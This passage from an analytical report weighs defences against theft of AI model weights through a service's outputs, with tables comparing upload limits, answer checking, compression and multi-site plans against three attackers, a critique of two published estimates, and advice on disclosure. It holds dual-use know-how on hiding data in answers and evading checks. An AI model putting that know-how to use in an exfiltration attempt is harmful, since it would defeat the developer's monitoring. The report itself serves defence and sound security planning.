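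The table applies a small version of this to the 62.5-gigabyte payload. For a service that sends 500 billion tokens a day, it compares five plans against three attackers. The first attacker has 0.2 per cent of the accounts, the second can read every answer, and the third ignores the answers and takes over the whole connection.

| Plan | 0.2% of accounts | Reads every answer | Takes over the connection |
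|---|---|---|---|
| 1 TB limit only | 133 days | 6.4 hours | 1.5 hours |
| Answer checking, 1 TB limit | 17 years | 12.5 days | 1.5 hours |
| Compression, 90 GB limit | 133 days | 17 hours | 17 hours |
| Checking and compression, 90 GB limit | 17 years | 12.5 days | 17 hours |
| The same, divided among three separate sites | 51 years | 37.5 days | 50 hours |

The 133 days is shorter than the earlier 313 because the hidden fraction is 0.23 for two-byte tokens, instead of the published 0.1.

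The 1-terabyte limit is enough on its own against the attacker with 0.2 per cent of the accounts, but it fails within hours against the other two. If the service is divided among three sites, the attacker who reads every answer would need more than 30 days, provided that the attacker is inside only one site. But this also creates three copies of the weights to defend, which could make a break-in more likely.

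Under every plan, an attacker who takes over the connection could steal the weights in less than 30 days. For that case, the developer needs a different requirement, such as being able to cut the connection within 50 hours, which it can test in exercises.

Robust decision making also involves revising the plan over time. The developer picks warning signs in advance and decides how to respond to each. For the three-site plan, one warning sign is growth in traffic. Each site sends the equivalent of 333 gigabytes a day before compression, and T falls below 30 days once that passes 417 gigabytes, a 25 per cent increase. If output grew as fast as the number of tokens processed through Google's API, that increase would take less than two months. Other warning signs would be a rise in suspicious tokens, or a demonstration that a large model still works when compressed below half a bit per parameter.

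These five plans and three attackers are only an illustration. A real analysis would also vary the payload, the traffic and the reliability of the checks, and might run thousands of combinations.

### Judging a published estimate

Eight questions cover most of the errors found so far in estimates of T. The table applies these questions to Brown and colleagues' claim that compression cuts the time theft takes "from months to days", and to Rinberg and colleagues' claim that checking answers slows theft 200-fold.

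| Question | "From months to days" | 200-fold slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Are the units right? | In the formula, yes, but the compression described as 16-fold is about 14-fold | Daily traffic should be in gigabytes, not gigabits, and the false-positive rate appears with two values |
| Does anything count twice? | Not in the paper, but applying the 1/32 ratio to a 4-bit file would count some compression twice | Not in the paper, but applying the slowdown to a T that assumes s = 0.1 would count some of the restriction twice |
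| Do upper limits appear as typical values? | The table of inputs marks them as limits, but the abstract doesn't mention them | No, the paper presents 0.5% as the most that could leak |
| Is the output the one that matters? | Time falls from months to days in one profile, but the chance of success changes most in another | It is a ratio, so it doesn't show whether T is long enough |
| Do the ranges have reasons? | Weak ones for accounts, images and detection | The tests cover models of up to 30 billion parameters, far smaller than the largest |
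| Could inputs depend on each other? | Yes, since faster leaks are easier to detect | Yes, since an attacker could choose prompts with more acceptable tokens |
| Does the claim survive other forms of the model? | The ratio between the times does at a constant leak rate, but the chance of success doesn't | It holds for any way of hiding data in logged answers, but not for other routes |
| What would change the conclusion? | With a tenth of the accounts, it becomes "years to weeks" | If 1% of traffic escapes the log, the slowdown is 67-fold |

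Both papers are better than one would expect from the number of faults. Brown and colleagues give every input and explain how they arrived at it, so others can recalculate their result. They also list the main limitations. Readers can rely on their finding that a smaller payload shortens the theft in proportion, but not on their estimate of how many days it would take.

Rinberg and colleagues limit how much data a thief could hide by any method, so they don't have to guess which method the thief would use. They also state their system's assumptions and write that it can't protect the weights by itself. They found only a slight loss of performance with prompts of up to 12,000 tokens, but they leave open how much an attacker could gain by choosing prompts carefully. They claim a reduction of at least 100-fold in their introduction, but give a figure of 200-fold in their abstract. The lower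 figure is safer for planning, at least until a provider has shown that its log is complete. At 100-fold, stealing 62.5 gigabytes from a service that sends 1 terabyte a day would take about six days.

An estimate can pass all eight questions and still mislead the people who use it. In *Five ways to ensure that models serve society*, Saltelli, Bammer and colleagues (2020) ask modellers to pay attention to assumptions, hubris, framing, consequences and unknowns. Under hubris, they describe a model of the proposed nuclear waste repository at Yucca Mountain in the United States. It had 286 sub-models and thousands of parameters, but one key variable, the time water would take to seep down to the waste, was uncertain by a factor of a thousand. The covert share is a similarly uncertain key variable in estimates of T. Simulating a data centre's network in detail would do little to improve an estimate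 as long as the covert share could be anything from 0.02 to 100 per cent.

They also warn against false precision and against treating thought experiments as predictions. The figure of 187.5 days for a compressed model and a text service is useful for checking arithmetic, but in a policy document "about six months, if the attacker has 200,000 accounts" would be more honest. The 30-day requirement is a choice about how much risk to accept. The developer, its customers and a regulator may each want a different number, and calculating T cannot settle which is right.

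### What a developer can publish

To judge a claim that theft is impractical, an outsider needs some of the figures behind it, but some of those figures would help a thief. Information value gives a rough test here too. A figure is dangerous to publish if learning it would improve an attacker's plan.

An estimate passes this test most easily if it assumes a well-informed attacker. For example, if the developer calculated T for a thief who knows the upload limit and uses all of it, publishing the limit doesn't shorten T. But publishing a detail weakens the defence if the estimate depends on the thief not knowing it. The table shows a suggested way to divide the information on this basis.

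| Subject | Reasonable to publish | Better kept for auditors |
|---|---|---|
| Result | The minimum T, the payload and the kind of attacker it assumes | Weaker results for particular sites or servers |
| Upload limit | Its order of magnitude, and whether hardware enforces it | Burst allowances and exceptions |
| Answer checking | That it happens, and roughly how often | How the system picks answers, and the level that triggers an alarm |
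| Detection | That exercises take place, and whether the team met its target | Response times at particular hours, and leaks the team missed |
| Compression | The bits per parameter used in the estimate | The method, and how well each compressed copy worked |

Announcing that random checks exist may even help the defender. Rinberg and colleagues compare the checks to the panopticon, a prison design in which inmates could never tell whether the guard was watching. The comparison works only if the attacker knows about the checks but can't predict them.

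Researchers face a similar problem. Brown and colleagues acknowledge in two sentences that their work could help attackers and say they aim to support defenders. Their estimate of T describes a hypothetical service, so it reveals little about any real one, but their compression results could be useful against many models. Rinberg and colleagues warn in their compression paper that an attacker could use the same techniques to get more information out per bit, but they propose no remedy.

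Secrecy also has drawbacks. Saltelli and colleagues argue that hiding uncertainty damages trust, and if a developer publishes no figures, outsiders can't tell a strong limit from a token one. A short public statement could avoid most of the risk of disclosure. For the three-site plan, the developer might state that stealing a copy at half a bit per parameter would take at least 30 days, even if the attacker could read every answer from one site, provided that the answer checks work. The developer should also name the auditor who saw the full calculation, give the date, and state how much traffic could grow before the claim no longer holds.
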